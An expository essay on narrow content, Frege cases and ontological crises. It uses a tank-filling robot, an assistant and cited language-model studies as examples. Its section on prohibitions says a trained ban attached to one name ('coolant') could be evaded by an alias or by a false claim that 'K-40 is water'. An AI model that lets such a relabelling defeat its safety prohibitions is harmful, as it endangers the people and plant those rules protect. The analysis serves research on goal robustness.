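How far training answers Fodor depends on what he was demanding. Training helps explain why the pairings we meet are mostly sensible, so the pairing is no longer a brute fact. It doesn't show that strange pairings are impossible, because it is only a fact about how some systems come to have both factors. But it seems reasonable to demand only the explanation. Once Senor has removed the contradiction, a strange pairing is only a very unlikely accident, and it isn't clear why a theory of content should rule that out.

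Accidents are a problem for the idea that training *determines* reference, however. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce a network identical to the robot's, and someone installs it in a new robot in plant A. The network has the same role, but no training shaped it. If W can get a referent only from training, the new robot's W refers to nothing, and its goal has no satisfaction condition. That is hard to accept, since the new robot would keep the tank full just as well as the trained one.

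An ordinary copy of the trained network is easier to explain, because the copy has its role as a result of the original's training. For the random network, a defender of the training theory could say that W gradually acquires a referent as the robot deals with the water in its tank. But if so, training is not the only thing that can connect a role with the world.

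## Narrow content as a function from environments to satisfaction conditions

The same network could have different referents if its history were different. So we could describe what the network itself contributes as a rule that pairs each possible history with a referent. Several philosophers have proposed that narrow content is a rule of this kind, a function that takes an environment and returns a wide content.

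### From "I" to "water"

This proposal is modeled on how the word "I" works. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished the *content* of a sentence on a particular occasion from its *character*, which is a function from contexts to contents. What Ana says with "I am hungry" is true if Ana is hungry, and what Ben says with the same sentence is true if Ben is hungry. The sentence has the same character both times, because "I" always refers to whoever is speaking.

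Stephen White (1982) and Jerry Fodor (1987) applied the idea to thoughts about things like water. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oscar and his twin share a function that returns H2O for Oscar's environment and XYZ for his twin's. The function can't depend only on where the thinker is now, since a short trip to Twin Earth doesn't change what Oscar is thinking about. White's function therefore takes the context in which the thinker acquired the concept and returns a second function, which takes the context in which she is using it and returns a wide content. Fodor's simpler function gives the same results if we count the thinker's history as part of the context.

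The tank robot seems to need both contexts. Its symbol for the liquid, W, works like "water", so what it refers to depends on where the robot trained. But "the tank" works more like "here", because the robot's sensor and valve serve one tank at a time. On this reading, a robot that trained in plant A and now works in plant B has the goal that B's tank be full of water.

Block holds that conceptual role determines the function. He has already argued, with the example of Moses, that a term's role in our thinking determines which theory of reference is true of it. A theory of reference has to explain how the referent depends on context. For example, if a causal theory is true of "water", then in any context the word refers to the liquid with the right causal connection to its use. So by determining which theory is true of a term, conceptual role also determines the function.

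Block thinks that only a small part of a term's role determines the function. People infer "colourless" from "water", but someone who thought that pure water was slightly blue would still be referring to the same liquid. Block tentatively suggests that the part that determines the function may be the same for all natural kind terms. If so, "copper" and "tin" would follow the same rule and refer to different metals only because the words have different histories.

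This gives Block a reason not to identify narrow content with the function. He wants narrow content to explain behaviour, and much of what explains behaviour doesn't affect reference. Two people might refer to water by the same rule, but only one of them might know that it conducts electricity, and so unplug the toaster before wiping up a spill. Block named the proposal the "mapping theory" in his 1991 paper "What Narrow Content Is Not".

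Stephen Stich makes a similar complaint about Fodor's version in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*. He quotes Fodor's own description of it as "a 'no content' account of narrow content" and argues that it sorts mental states too coarsely for a serious scientific psychology. Fodor later gave up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

### The function for the two robots

These accounts are mainly about beliefs and words. But Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, treats the satisfaction conditions of desires as contents in the same way as the truth conditions of beliefs, so we can extend the function to goals. Let G be the goal state that the two tank robots share, and let f_G(e) be the satisfaction condition that G has if the robot acquired it in environment e. Each of the three descriptions of the robots' goals gives a different function:

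| What the goal concerns | f_G(plant A) | f_G(plant B) | Does a robot from A achieve its goal by filling B's tank with coolant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liquid itself | The tank is full of water | The tank is full of coolant | No |
| Whatever triggers the sensor | The tank is full of whatever triggers the sensor | The tank is full of whatever triggers the sensor | Yes |
| The sensor | The sensor fires | The sensor fires | Yes |

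The robots have the same function whichever row is correct. In the top row their goals differ, so engineers who knew the function would still need to know where a robot trained to identify its goal. In the other two rows the function returns the same condition for both plants, so training history makes no difference to the goal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises two problems for the top row. The function doesn't have a satisfaction condition of its own, so it may not count as content. The function is also hard to put into words. "They both want a tank full of water" is false of the robot in plant B, and any other ordinary word for the liquid would probably have the same problem.

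### Chalmers's version

Chalmers argues in *The Components of Content* (1995) that narrow content does have truth conditions of its own. His argument depends on two ways of thinking about a possible world in which XYZ fills the lakes. We can consider it *as counterfactual*, holding fixed that water is H2O, in which case its lakes contain no water. Or we can consider it *as actual*, supposing that our own world turns out to be like that, in which case water is XYZ.

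A world considered as actual needs a *centre*, which is a marked individual and time. Otherwise, in a universe that contains both Earth and Twin Earth, we couldn't tell which liquid "water" picks out. Chalmers writes F(v, w) for what a concept refers to in world w if the centred world v turns out to be actual. He then defines two functions:

- The *primary intension* takes each v to F(v, v′), where v′ is the same world without its centre.
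- The *secondary intension* takes each w to F(a, w), where a is the thinker's actual world.

The primary intension is narrow because it already covers the different ways the thinker's world might turn out, while the secondary intension depends on how the world actually turned out and is therefore wide.

To apply this to the robots' goal, assume that the goal concerns the liquid itself. Consider three scenarios, the last of which is the robot that someone has moved from plant A to plant B:

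| Scenario considered as actual | Is the goal satisfied in scenario 1? | In scenario 2? | In scenario 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trained with water, tank now full of water | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Trained with coolant, tank now full of coolant | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Trained with water, tank now full of coolant | Yes | No | No |

Each row gives a wide satisfaction condition. The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the narrow one, which is satisfied in scenarios 1 and 2 but not in scenario 3. Roughly, the narrow condition is that the tank is full of the liquid the robot trained with. Both robots have this condition, so in one sense they want the same thing, much as two people do when they both want to go home.

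Chalmers doesn't require the thinker to have the thought in every world where we evaluate it. His concept "I" picks out the individual at the centre even if that individual is in a coma. This is useful for some goals, such as a robot's goal that every machine in the plant be switched off. That goal can be satisfied in a scenario centred on a robot that is itself switched off and so has no active goals. A function that covered only environments in which the robot has the goal would omit this scenario.

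To find a primary intension, Chalmers asks what the thinker would conclude if a given scenario turned out to be actual. He traces a similar method to Rudolf Carnap, who proposed that we can learn what someone means by "horse" if we describe cases and ask which are horses. The tank robot can't answer such questions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists nonhuman animals as a possible problem for the method.

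The nearest substitute is to observe the robot in scenario 3. It accepts that the tank is full of W and leaves the valve alone, so by this test W picks out whatever triggers the sensor, and the top row of the earlier table is wrong. The robot with the better model has a separate sentence for water. If it learned that the pipes carry coolant, it could instead conclude that the tank doesn't hold water, even though the sensor is firing.

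### When the robot moves

Suppose the goal does concern the liquid itself, and someone moves the robot from plant A to plant B. Block's astronaut was still talking about H2O when radioing "Surrounded by water" from Twin Earth. By the same reasoning, the robot's goal still concerns water at first. When the robot fills the tank with coolant, the sensor fires and the robot stops. It has failed, but nothing in its behaviour or network indicates the failure.

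But the referent may change if the robot stays. Tyler Burge introduced cases of *slow switching*, in which someone moves to Twin Earth for good. The longer Oscar lives there, interacting with XYZ instead of H2O, the more plausible it becomes that his "water" thoughts are about XYZ. Oscar doesn't notice any change. If the same thing happened to the robot, W would come to refer to coolant, and an outcome that used to count as a failure would count as a success.

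When W's referent would change depends on the theory of reference. On a causal theory, coolant accounts for more of W's history every day, and it would be hard to name the day the referent changed. If reference depends on training, the referent would never change if the robot's network stopped changing when it left plant A, but it might change fairly soon if the robot kept learning in plant B. So e has to be a whole history, such as three years in plant A followed by eight months in plant B, and not just the name of a plant.

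The engineers couldn't detect a switch by comparing the robot's network with a backup, because the switch needn't change the network. Asking the robot wouldn't help either. If it could describe its goal, it would report that it wants a tank full of W, and the report would be correct both before and after the switch, because W would change its referent in both the report and the goal. Paul Boghossian used slow switching to raise a problem about self-knowledge, since it seems odd that Oscar could know what he is thinking without noticing the change. Burge answers that people can know the contents of their thoughts without being able to tell whether two contents are the same.

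Its records are harder to deal with. Suppose the robot stored "The tank was full of W on Monday" while in plant A. If W now refers to coolant in old records too, a true record has become false without anyone editing it. If old records keep the old referent, the robot will combine them with new observations as though both were about the same liquid.

### Goals that are indexical by design

Some goals are supposed to change their referent. Suppose designers give an AI assistant the goal "help the user I am now talking to". While the assistant is talking to Ana, it satisfies the goal by helping her. As soon as Ben logs in and takes her place, it can satisfy the goal only by helping him, as the designers intended.

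Both kinds of goal involve a function from contexts to satisfaction conditions, but they lead to different predictions when the context changes. The tank robot's satisfaction condition depends on the context in which it acquired the goal, so after the move to plant B it is at first trying to fill the tank with the wrong liquid for that plant. The assistant's satisfaction condition depends on the context in which it is using the goal, so its goal concerns the right user as soon as Ben logs in.

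With a goal like the robot's, designers therefore have to decide which liquids appear in training and what the scoring rewards, since the robot won't look up the referent again. With the assistant, they instead have to specify who counts as the user, which could be the person typing, the account owner, or whoever is behind another program that sends the requests.

They also have to specify when the referent is fixed. If the assistant fixes it when it takes on a task, it may still be working for Ana after Ben arrives at noon, and may make him wait. If it identifies the user again at every moment, it will drop Ana's half-finished task when Ben arrives. Neither rule seems right in every case, and the phrase "the user I am now talking to" doesn't determine which one applies.

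The engineers could build a tank robot of this second kind, whose goal is for the tank to be full of whatever liquid the local manual specifies. In plant B it would succeed at once by filling the tank with coolant. The disadvantage is that anyone who could edit the manual could change what satisfies the robot's goal.

### Whether such functions come too cheaply

According to the course handout *What's in the head* (2025), Robert Stalnaker objected that Fodor explains what narrow content is supposed to do, but not how to specify the functions or how the thinker's head determines them. Without such an account, functions of this kind are easy to find. For example, we can pair each place a brick might lie with the address of the nearest post office. Any exact duplicate of the brick has the same function, but bricks don't represent post offices.

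Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne (2020) similarly note in *Précis of narrow content* that a rule assigning every possible thought the same content counts as narrow. So narrow content obviously exists in this sense, and the interesting question is whether any version of it is useful.

Block's view offers an answer to the problem of the brick, because the robot's role affects what W refers to, while nothing about how the brick works affects which post office is nearest. If W responded to the temperature of the tank instead of the sensor, the robot would have a different function for the same two plants. But Block also needs the role to settle which theory of reference applies. That is plausible for "Moses", because people have firm views about imaginary cases. The simple tank robot has no such views, and its role fits all three functions in the first table, so Stalnaker's objection still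 seems right for this robot.

Stalnaker also compares narrow content to footprints. A footprint is a print that a foot made. We can define a "narrow footprint" as any foot-shaped dent, whatever caused it, but this works only because feet have roughly the same shape. If "footprint" also covered hoof and paw prints, the narrow version would be a useless mixture of shapes. Similarly, robots that keep tanks full of water may have very little in common internally. The function account can allow for this, since it requires only that exact duplicates share a function, but then it doesn't help much to compare robots with different designs.

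A further problem is what to hold fixed as e varies. The definition of f_G assumes that we can recognise the same goal in different environments. Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that the likely ways of doing this for beliefs all give the wrong results. The same options are available for G:

- **The network alone.** Engineers could install the robot's network at a car park, with a sensor that fires when every space is taken and an output that raises the barrier. Then f_G(car park) would be that the car park is full of cars. (Beliefs have a similar problem, because the mental sentence that Oscar uses for "water is wet" might say that dogs have fur in some other thinker's mental language.)
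- **The wide content.** The robot in plant B then doesn't have G at all, if its goal concerns coolant, and f_G can never return coolant.
- **The narrow content.** This gives the right results, but it is circular, because f_G was supposed to tell us what the narrow content is.

Following Block's 1986 theory, we could hold the conceptual role fixed, since we can describe a role without mentioning what anything refers to. This excludes the sentence about dogs, because a thought about fur has different connections with other thoughts. It doesn't exclude the car park, because Block's roles cover only what happens between the sensors and the motors, and the signals there could be identical.

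Perhaps that result is correct, and the network would have a goal about cars if it had trained at the car park. Either way, the engineers needn't worry about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests treating narrowness as relative to a set of possibilities, so the engineers could consider only the plants where they might train the robot. If all of those plants use water, f_G returns the same condition for each.

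### Mirror Man

The most sustained attack on narrow content is a book, *Narrow Content* by Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2018). They argue that a useful narrow content should at least determine whether a thought is true, given the circumstances in which it occurs. They then describe a series of cases in which duplicate thoughts have different truth values:

1. Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Only Varnsen is right, so the circumstances must include who is thinking.
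2. Loop Lady's inner life repeats itself exactly, and the same thought is true at one time and false at another. So the circumstances must include the time.
3. Mirror Man has a perfectly symmetrical brain. On one side he sees a man called Kit, and on the other a perfect wax copy. He thinks "Kit is human" once with each half of his brain, and only one of the two thoughts is true.

Mirror Man has both thoughts at the same time. The thoughts are exact duplicates, so they must have the same narrow content. So a content that depends only on the world, the thinker and the time can't give both thoughts the right truth value.

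We can build a similar case for f_G. Suppose a symmetrical robot looks after a tank of water with its left half and a tank of coolant with its right half, and has a W in each half. It acquired both goals in the same environment, so f_G(e) can't return water for one and coolant for the other. The problem may arise even without perfect symmetry. If Block is right that "copper" and "tin" might follow the same rule, an environment that contains both metals doesn't determine which word refers to which metal.

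The obvious repair is to make the particular state a second input to the function, so that the left W refers to whatever has the right connection with the left W. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne accept that a move like this avoids their counterexamples, but they ask what such contents would explain, since we could give every thought the same content and attribute all differences in truth to the circumstances. This is again the objection that such functions are too easy to construct, and the best reply is still that the function has to depend on the role.

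Chalmers, in his review of *Narrow Content*, accepts that Mirror Man refutes the most popular account of narrow content, but denies that the argument favours externalism over internalism about content. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy who has two matching thoughts, that Kit1 is being observed and that Kit2 is being observed. Only Kit1 is being observed, by someone outside the galaxy. By the same reasoning, what the thoughts are about would have to depend on something outside the galaxy, which seems wrong. The thoughts differ in content simply because Kit1 and Kit2 are different individuals.

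Chalmers therefore lets contents involve particular inner states, as in "the cause of *this* experience". Exact duplicates don't strictly share such contents, because each has its own experiences, but such contents still don't depend on the environment. Bourget and Mendelovici agree in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* that the real dispute is whether content depends on the environment.

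Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne raise another objection to views like this. The thought "Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular" ought to be knowable without evidence. But if each occurrence of the name has its own content, the two occurrences might refer to different people. Chalmers suggests tying the content to the type of mental word, which both occurrences share. The tank robot needs something similar, because its plan makes sense only if W refers to the same liquid in its goal of filling the tank with W and its belief that the valve lets in W.

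Other critics think the cases fail as objections to narrow content. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, argues that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne do not separate indexical thoughts from other thoughts, and that many of their arguments are irrelevant as a result. Varnsen's thought about room 250 is indexical, as is the assistant's goal, but W is not. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five ways of interpreting Mirror Man and argues that none of them refutes internalism, the view that content depends only on what is inside the thinker.

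In his *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, Jerzak (2020) says the book largely ignores the use of content to explain behaviour. He also asks whether Mirror Man is one thinker or two, and quotes Stalnaker's doubt that we can identify a belief without mentioning its content. If Stalnaker is right, we can't take a single goal state G and ask what it would have been about in another environment. We would have to assign contents to the whole agent instead. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have since conceded that, on one way of doing this, Mirror Man would not be a threat.

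The tank robot has a separate goal state only because the example stipulates one. If a real network's goals depended on its dispositions as a whole, f_G would have to be defined for the entire network and return everything the network would be trying to achieve if it had trained in e.

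## When an agent wants a thing under one description and not another

In a *Frege case*, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, an agent has two representations of one thing without knowing that they represent the same thing. This differs from a Twin Earth case, in which two agents have matching representations of different things. Someone who has never learned that Cicero is Tully is in a Frege case about belief. The standard example for desire is Oedipus.

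In the Greek myth, Oedipus hears a prophecy that he will marry his mother. He leaves home to avoid it, not knowing that the couple who raised him aren't his birth parents. Later he marries Jocasta, the widowed queen of Thebes, who is his birth mother.

### Two desires about one woman

If the content of a desire is just what it refers to, then, as Senor explains, Oedipus's desire to marry Jocasta has the same content as a desire to marry his mother. Since he wants to marry Jocasta and wants not to marry his mother, he would both want and not want the same thing. *Solving Frege's Puzzle* (Heck 2012) quotes a remark of Fodor's that goes further. If Jocasta is the tallest woman in Greece, then by reference alone Oedipus also wants to marry the tallest woman in Greece. But only the description "Jocasta" helps to explain what he tried to do.

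A defender of reference alone could reply that "my mother" doesn't simply stand for a woman. It picks her out by a property, which the name "Jocasta" doesn't mention. To avoid this complication, suppose that Oedipus has a mental name, "Mother", for the woman who gave birth to him. On McGinn's version of the two-factor theory, his desires are then:

- ⟨Oedipus marries Jocasta, role of "I marry Jocasta"⟩
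- ⟨Oedipus doesn't marry Jocasta, role of "I don't marry Mother"⟩

Whatever Oedipus does, one of his two desires will go unfulfilled, but the difference in role keeps the contradiction out of his thinking. People notice that their goals conflict by reasoning about them, and nothing in Oedipus's reasoning connects "Jocasta" with "Mother". A man who knew who Jocasta was and was torn about marrying her would have desires with the same two satisfaction conditions, but he would hesitate, which Oedipus doesn't do.

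### The wedding in numbers

Suppose Oedipus has a credence of 0.001 that Jocasta is Mother, and the wedding itself gives him no evidence about it. He assigns a utility of +10 to marrying a Jocasta who isn't Mother, −1000 to marrying one who is, and 0 to staying single. Then:

V(I marry Jocasta) = 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1000) = 9.99 − 1 = 8.99

For Oedipus, V(I marry Jocasta) is higher than the value of staying single, so he proposes to her. But V(I marry Mother) is −1000. By the earlier result about desirability, a coherent agent can value two sentences this differently only if they have different roles. When Oedipus learns that Jocasta is Mother, V(I marry Jocasta) also falls to −1000.

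The decision was closer than it looks from the expected utility of 8.99, because marrying Jocasta becomes worse than staying single once his credence that she is his mother passes 10/1010, or about 1%. Finding out for certain before the wedding would have raised his expected utility from 8.99 to 9.99, because he could have called it off if she was his mother. Asking around first would therefore have been worth up to 1 unit to him, a tenth of the value of a good marriage.

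When Oedipus learned that Jocasta was his mother, only his belief changed, not his goal in the sense that matters for judging his values. His utilities were the same before and after. Even on the day he proposed, the desirability of marrying Jocasta *if she is Mother* was −1000. That number would have changed if he had decided that there was nothing wrong with marrying one's mother.

But he did lose a goal state. A state that had steered him toward marrying Jocasta stopped doing so, and an observer who knew nothing about his credences might conclude that he had changed what he cared about. The observer could find out by asking him beforehand what he would do if Jocasta turned out to be his mother. (A real Oedipus might go on longing for Jocasta after he knew, which a single number for each outcome describes badly.)

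The calculation also raises a problem for the view that content is reference alone. On that view, "Jocasta is Mother" has the same content as "Jocasta is Jocasta", so Oedipus has nothing to doubt. The obvious reply is that credences attach to mental sentences, as Field holds, rather than to contents.

### Two symbols, one content

That reply leads to the main rival of the two-factor view, which Rupert (2008), in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, traces to Fodor. On this view, the content of a desire is just what it refers to, but a person can have two mental symbols for the same thing. Oedipus's symbols for Jocasta and for Mother have different causes and effects, so his desires are different states even though they concern the same woman. Both sides agree that he has two internal representations with the same referent, but they disagree about whether those representations differ in *content*.

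Whether content is reference alone affects how psychologists should state their generalisations. *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?* (Aydede and Robbins 2001) discusses the rule that, other things being equal, someone who desires an outcome and believes she can bring it about will try to. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother, believed he could avoid it, and married her without knowing who she was. If content is reference alone, he seems to be a counterexample. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor argued that Oedipus is only an exception, of the kind "other things being equal" allows.

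Fodor's reason was that agents are normally well enough informed that having "all the information that God has" wouldn't change what they do. Aydede and Robbins find this unhelpful if "normally" means "usually". Oedipus usually knows who people are and was mistaken only when he killed his father and married his mother, so he is a normal agent by that standard. If an agent counts as normal only on the occasions when he is well informed, Fodor needs an independent reason to exclude the other occasions.

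One of Fodor's premises is that you can't choose A over B unless you believe you would still prefer A if you knew all the facts. Aydede and Robbins reject this, and insurance seems to be a clear counterexample. A homeowner who buys fire insurance probably believes that, if she knew all the facts, she would know there won't be a fire and would rather keep the money.

Heck adds that people discover all the time that what they took to be two things are one. Looking out of a study window, Heck once saw a cat that looked like Joe, Heck's indoor cat, and took a minute or two to realise that it *was* Joe. If psychology treated Frege cases as breakdowns it needn't explain, it couldn't explain how anyone recognises anything. Heck reports that Fodor later gave up this defence.

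Almotahari and Gray (2020) defend a more careful version in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*. In their example, Fred wants his neighbour, Samuel Clemens, to think well of him. If he hears that Clemens is vain, he writes him a flattering letter. If he hears that *Twain* is vain, he does nothing, because he doesn't know that Twain is Clemens. Almotahari and Gray call two representations of a thing *coordinated* when the way they represent it directly encodes that it is the same thing, as the repeated "a" does in "Fa and Ga".

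On this view, coordination belongs to the machinery that implements beliefs and desires, not to their content. An albino raven doesn't refute the rule that ravens are black, since it is a raven with unusual genetics. Similarly, Fred has the relevant belief and desire, but in an unusual, uncoordinated way. This requires only that uncoordinated attitudes be abnormal as a basis for the action we are trying to explain, not that Frege cases be rare in general.

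Schneider's *Direct Reference, Psychological Explanation, and Frege Cases* also defends the view that content is reference alone. As Rupert reports, her principle is roughly that an agent will seem irrational if it has two unlinked symbols for the same thing and its success depends on linking them. Suppose a villain attacks a crowd, and many people run straight past Clark Kent while wishing that Superman were there. They behave alike, though perhaps no two of them have the same mental symbols. The principle still covers them all, because it requires only that each person have some unlinked pair. To explain why they run, Rupert adds that each person's active symbol is connected to others that mean things like "mild-mannered".

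### What would decide between them

Rupert denies that these connections are part of the symbol's content, but they look very much like Block's conceptual roles. If the two sides agree on the referents, the symbols and the connections, some of the dispute is about what to call "content", though there could still be reasons to favour one side.

Whether the generalisations should include roles depends on how common the exceptions are and whether they follow a pattern. If agents with quite different internal symbols keep failing in the same way, and we can predict the failures from the roles, it makes sense to include them. If the failures are scattered accidents, reference is probably enough.

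The other test uses two symbols that have the same role. Heck imagines someone with two symbols for "or" that obey the same rules of inference. This person could believe a sentence containing one symbol but not the matching sentence containing the other, because she hasn't worked out that they are equivalent. We could test goals in a similar way by teaching a system two names for one thing, attaching the same information to each, and training a preference under only one name. If the preference didn't carry over to the other name, it would depend on a difference between the symbols that Block's kind of role might not capture.

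A two-factor theorist could adopt Field's stricter definition, on which the names have different roles as long as the system isn't certain that they refer to the same thing. But this is the holistic version, and Heck objects that it makes explanations too fragile. On that version, Fred's belief that Clemens has died would have been a different belief if he hadn't also believed that Clemens once lived in Missouri, although the belief about Missouri has nothing to do with why the news upsets him.

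### One entity, several representations in AI systems

Language models can have information in one form and fail to use it in another. In an early example, the *reversal curse*, a model that had learned that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone often couldn't say who Mary Stone's husband was. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that models fail to connect their representation of a person they are reading about with their representation of the same person as an answer. When they gave each entity a single representation instead of a name, ordinary models learned to reverse facts. Their scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.975, where 1 means the right answer always ranks first.

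*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined whether different names for one entity produce similar internal activity. Across five models, summary scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.8, where 1 would mean that each entity's mentions formed a separate cluster. The models did worse when the names looked very different, and one scored only 0.5 for cases like the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. The researchers first compressed the activity with a method that used the entity labels, so the scores measure how much information can be extracted, and the models may not use all of it.

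Different languages provide a stricter test. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian. In one version they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 facts, such as where Einstein died. They then asked the model to pick the right completion from five plausible ones. Of the facts it got right in English, it also got this share right in Persian:

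| Training | Right in Persian |
|---|---|
| English only | 27.5% |
| All the Persian text | 59.7% |
| Persian text without the subjects | 39.9% |
| Subjects' names put back in neutral sentences | 35.6% |

Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference, so the drop came from losing the facts. Only a little knowledge carried over from English, and seeing the Persian names in uninformative sentences didn't help. The model had only 572 million parameters, so larger models may do better.

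A model that gives the same answer in two languages may not have a shared representation of the fact. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models had often stored the same fact twice. Editing the fact in one language could then leave the other copy unchanged, though this is an inference, since Oji and colleagues tested learning, not editing. Names may also matter within a single language. *LMEnt* (2025) compared facts that a model got right with facts that it got wrong. Among facts that came up often in training, the ones it got right had a slightly larger share of mentions that used an explicit name rather than an alias or pronoun.

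With pictures, researchers can check separately whether a model recognises a thing and whether it knows the relevant fact. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) kept only questions where the model could identify the pictured thing and could answer when given both the picture and the name. Seven models averaged 84.7% when given only the name and 42.05% when given only the picture. The selection somewhat favours the name, because the model had already answered every question with the name present, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

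*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in four newer models. In 13% to 21% of questions, depending on the model and dataset, the model recognised the pictured entity but got the fact right only when the question named the entity. A model counted as recognising an entity if it answered "yes" to the correct name and "no" to three wrong ones. That is easier than coming up with the name unprompted, so some of these failures may be failures of recognition.

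Models that reason at length before answering more often resemble Oedipus, who didn't know that Jocasta was his mother. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four such models and traced 76.3% of their errors to misidentifying the pictured entity. Telling the model what the entity was fixed 84.9% of those cases. The researchers also took questions the model sometimes got right and inserted hints into reasoning that had gone wrong. A distinctive detail, such as the keys that painters give Saint Peter, raised recognition by 13.3 percentage points if it came before the model's first wrong guess. A general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1 points.

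These results make it harder to treat Frege cases as exceptions in such models. If a model routinely stores information about a thing in separate places, uncoordinated pairs of representations are normal. But all of these experiments concern facts, and a model's goals might be better connected than its stored facts.

### Preferences and prohibitions

The closest evidence about preferences comes from Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave the 2024 model GPT-4o a list of positive and negative words and asked it to write "GPT" or "Claude" after each. A score of 1 meant that it always gave GPT the positive words and Claude the negative ones, and 0.5 meant no preference. The model scored 0.513 when the researchers told it nothing about its identity, 0.912 when they told it in the instructions that it was ChatGPT, and 0.004 when they told it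 that it was Claude.

The preference therefore seems to attach to something like "me" and to extend to whichever name the model connects with it. Lehr and colleagues found the same with Kingo, a made-up model that the tested models could have had no earlier opinion about. The model might just be playing a role, but telling another model, Gemini, to be neutral and unbiased didn't change its results. Even so, matching names with pleasant words is very different from pursuing a goal.

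None of these studies trained a prohibition under one name and tested it under another, so what follows is inference. Suppose a language model controls the valves in plant B, and the engineers have trained it never to release coolant into the drain. The stock list calls the coolant "K-40", and a worker asks the model to empty the K-40 pipe. If the model has Oedipus's credence and utilities, emptying the pipe has a desirability of 8.99, and it will open the drain. This could happen in at least three ways:

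- **The model doesn't know that K-40 is coolant.** Its goal is what the engineers wanted, and it needs only the missing fact.
- **It knows, but doesn't use the fact while planning.** It would answer correctly if someone asked whether K-40 is coolant. The results with pictures make this failure plausible, and a reminder at the right moment might prevent it.
- **Training attached the prohibition to the word "coolant".** The model would open the drain even with the identity in plain view. This isn't a Frege case, because the model never had the goal of keeping the liquid out of the drain.

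The engineers could add "K-40 is coolant" to the instructions and run the request again in a simulation. If the model now refuses, it probably lacked that fact before or didn't use it. If it still opens the drain, they should suspect that the prohibition covers only the word "coolant". Training the model on the prohibition under many names would help, but it wouldn't cover a name that someone invents later.

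A prohibition could also apply too broadly. Wang and Sun argue that learning about one entity can disturb what a model has learned about others with overlapping names, so a ban on K-40 might make the model refuse to release a harmless K-41. A false identity claim could instead keep a prohibition from applying when it should. Lehr and colleagues reversed GPT-4o's preference with one line of instructions, and someone who wanted the coolant in the drain might only have to tell the model that K-40 is water.

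## Whether a goal keeps its role or its referent when the world model changes

A model that learns that K-40 is coolant only has to connect two representations it already has. But sometimes an agent has to replace its representations because it finds that the world isn't divided up the way it thought. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) asked what should then happen to the agent's goals.

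The paper's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep some region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If its programmers give it a quantum model instead, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent then faces an *ontological crisis*, because its goal is defined in an ontology (the set of states or entities it uses to model the world) that it has replaced. Bayesian conditioning won't resolve the crisis because it can't add new possibilities.

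For a two-factor theorist, "keeping the goal" when an agent's world model changes could mean aiming at whatever plays the old role in the new model, or continuing to aim at the same thing in the world, even if its role has changed.

### Translating a utility function

De Blanc works with *finite state models*, which have a finite list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to some state, and the agent receives a sensor signal that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each signal in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The agent's possible actions and signals are the same in both.

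The old utility function U assigns values to old states, so the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. The translated utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the utility of the old state that φ returns. The map is *stochastic*, so it can return a probability distribution over old states. In that case, the new state gets the expected utility.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which needn't be an exact inverse. The idea is that each model should be able to simulate the other. Suppose we want to predict what action *x* will do in some new state. We can translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the old matrix T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the one that T₁ˣ gives directly. The same should hold if we start from the old model, and the two models should also predict the same signals after translation.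 The maps therefore minimise the sum of four terms:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all the states. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is 0 when they match, and infinite when the approximation rules out something that can actually happen. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the two signal terms, which makes the matrices the wrong size to multiply. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

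### Five cells instead of four

The paper tests the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A simple search from random starting points found several solutions that small changes couldn't improve. The best of ten runs gave this map:

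| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

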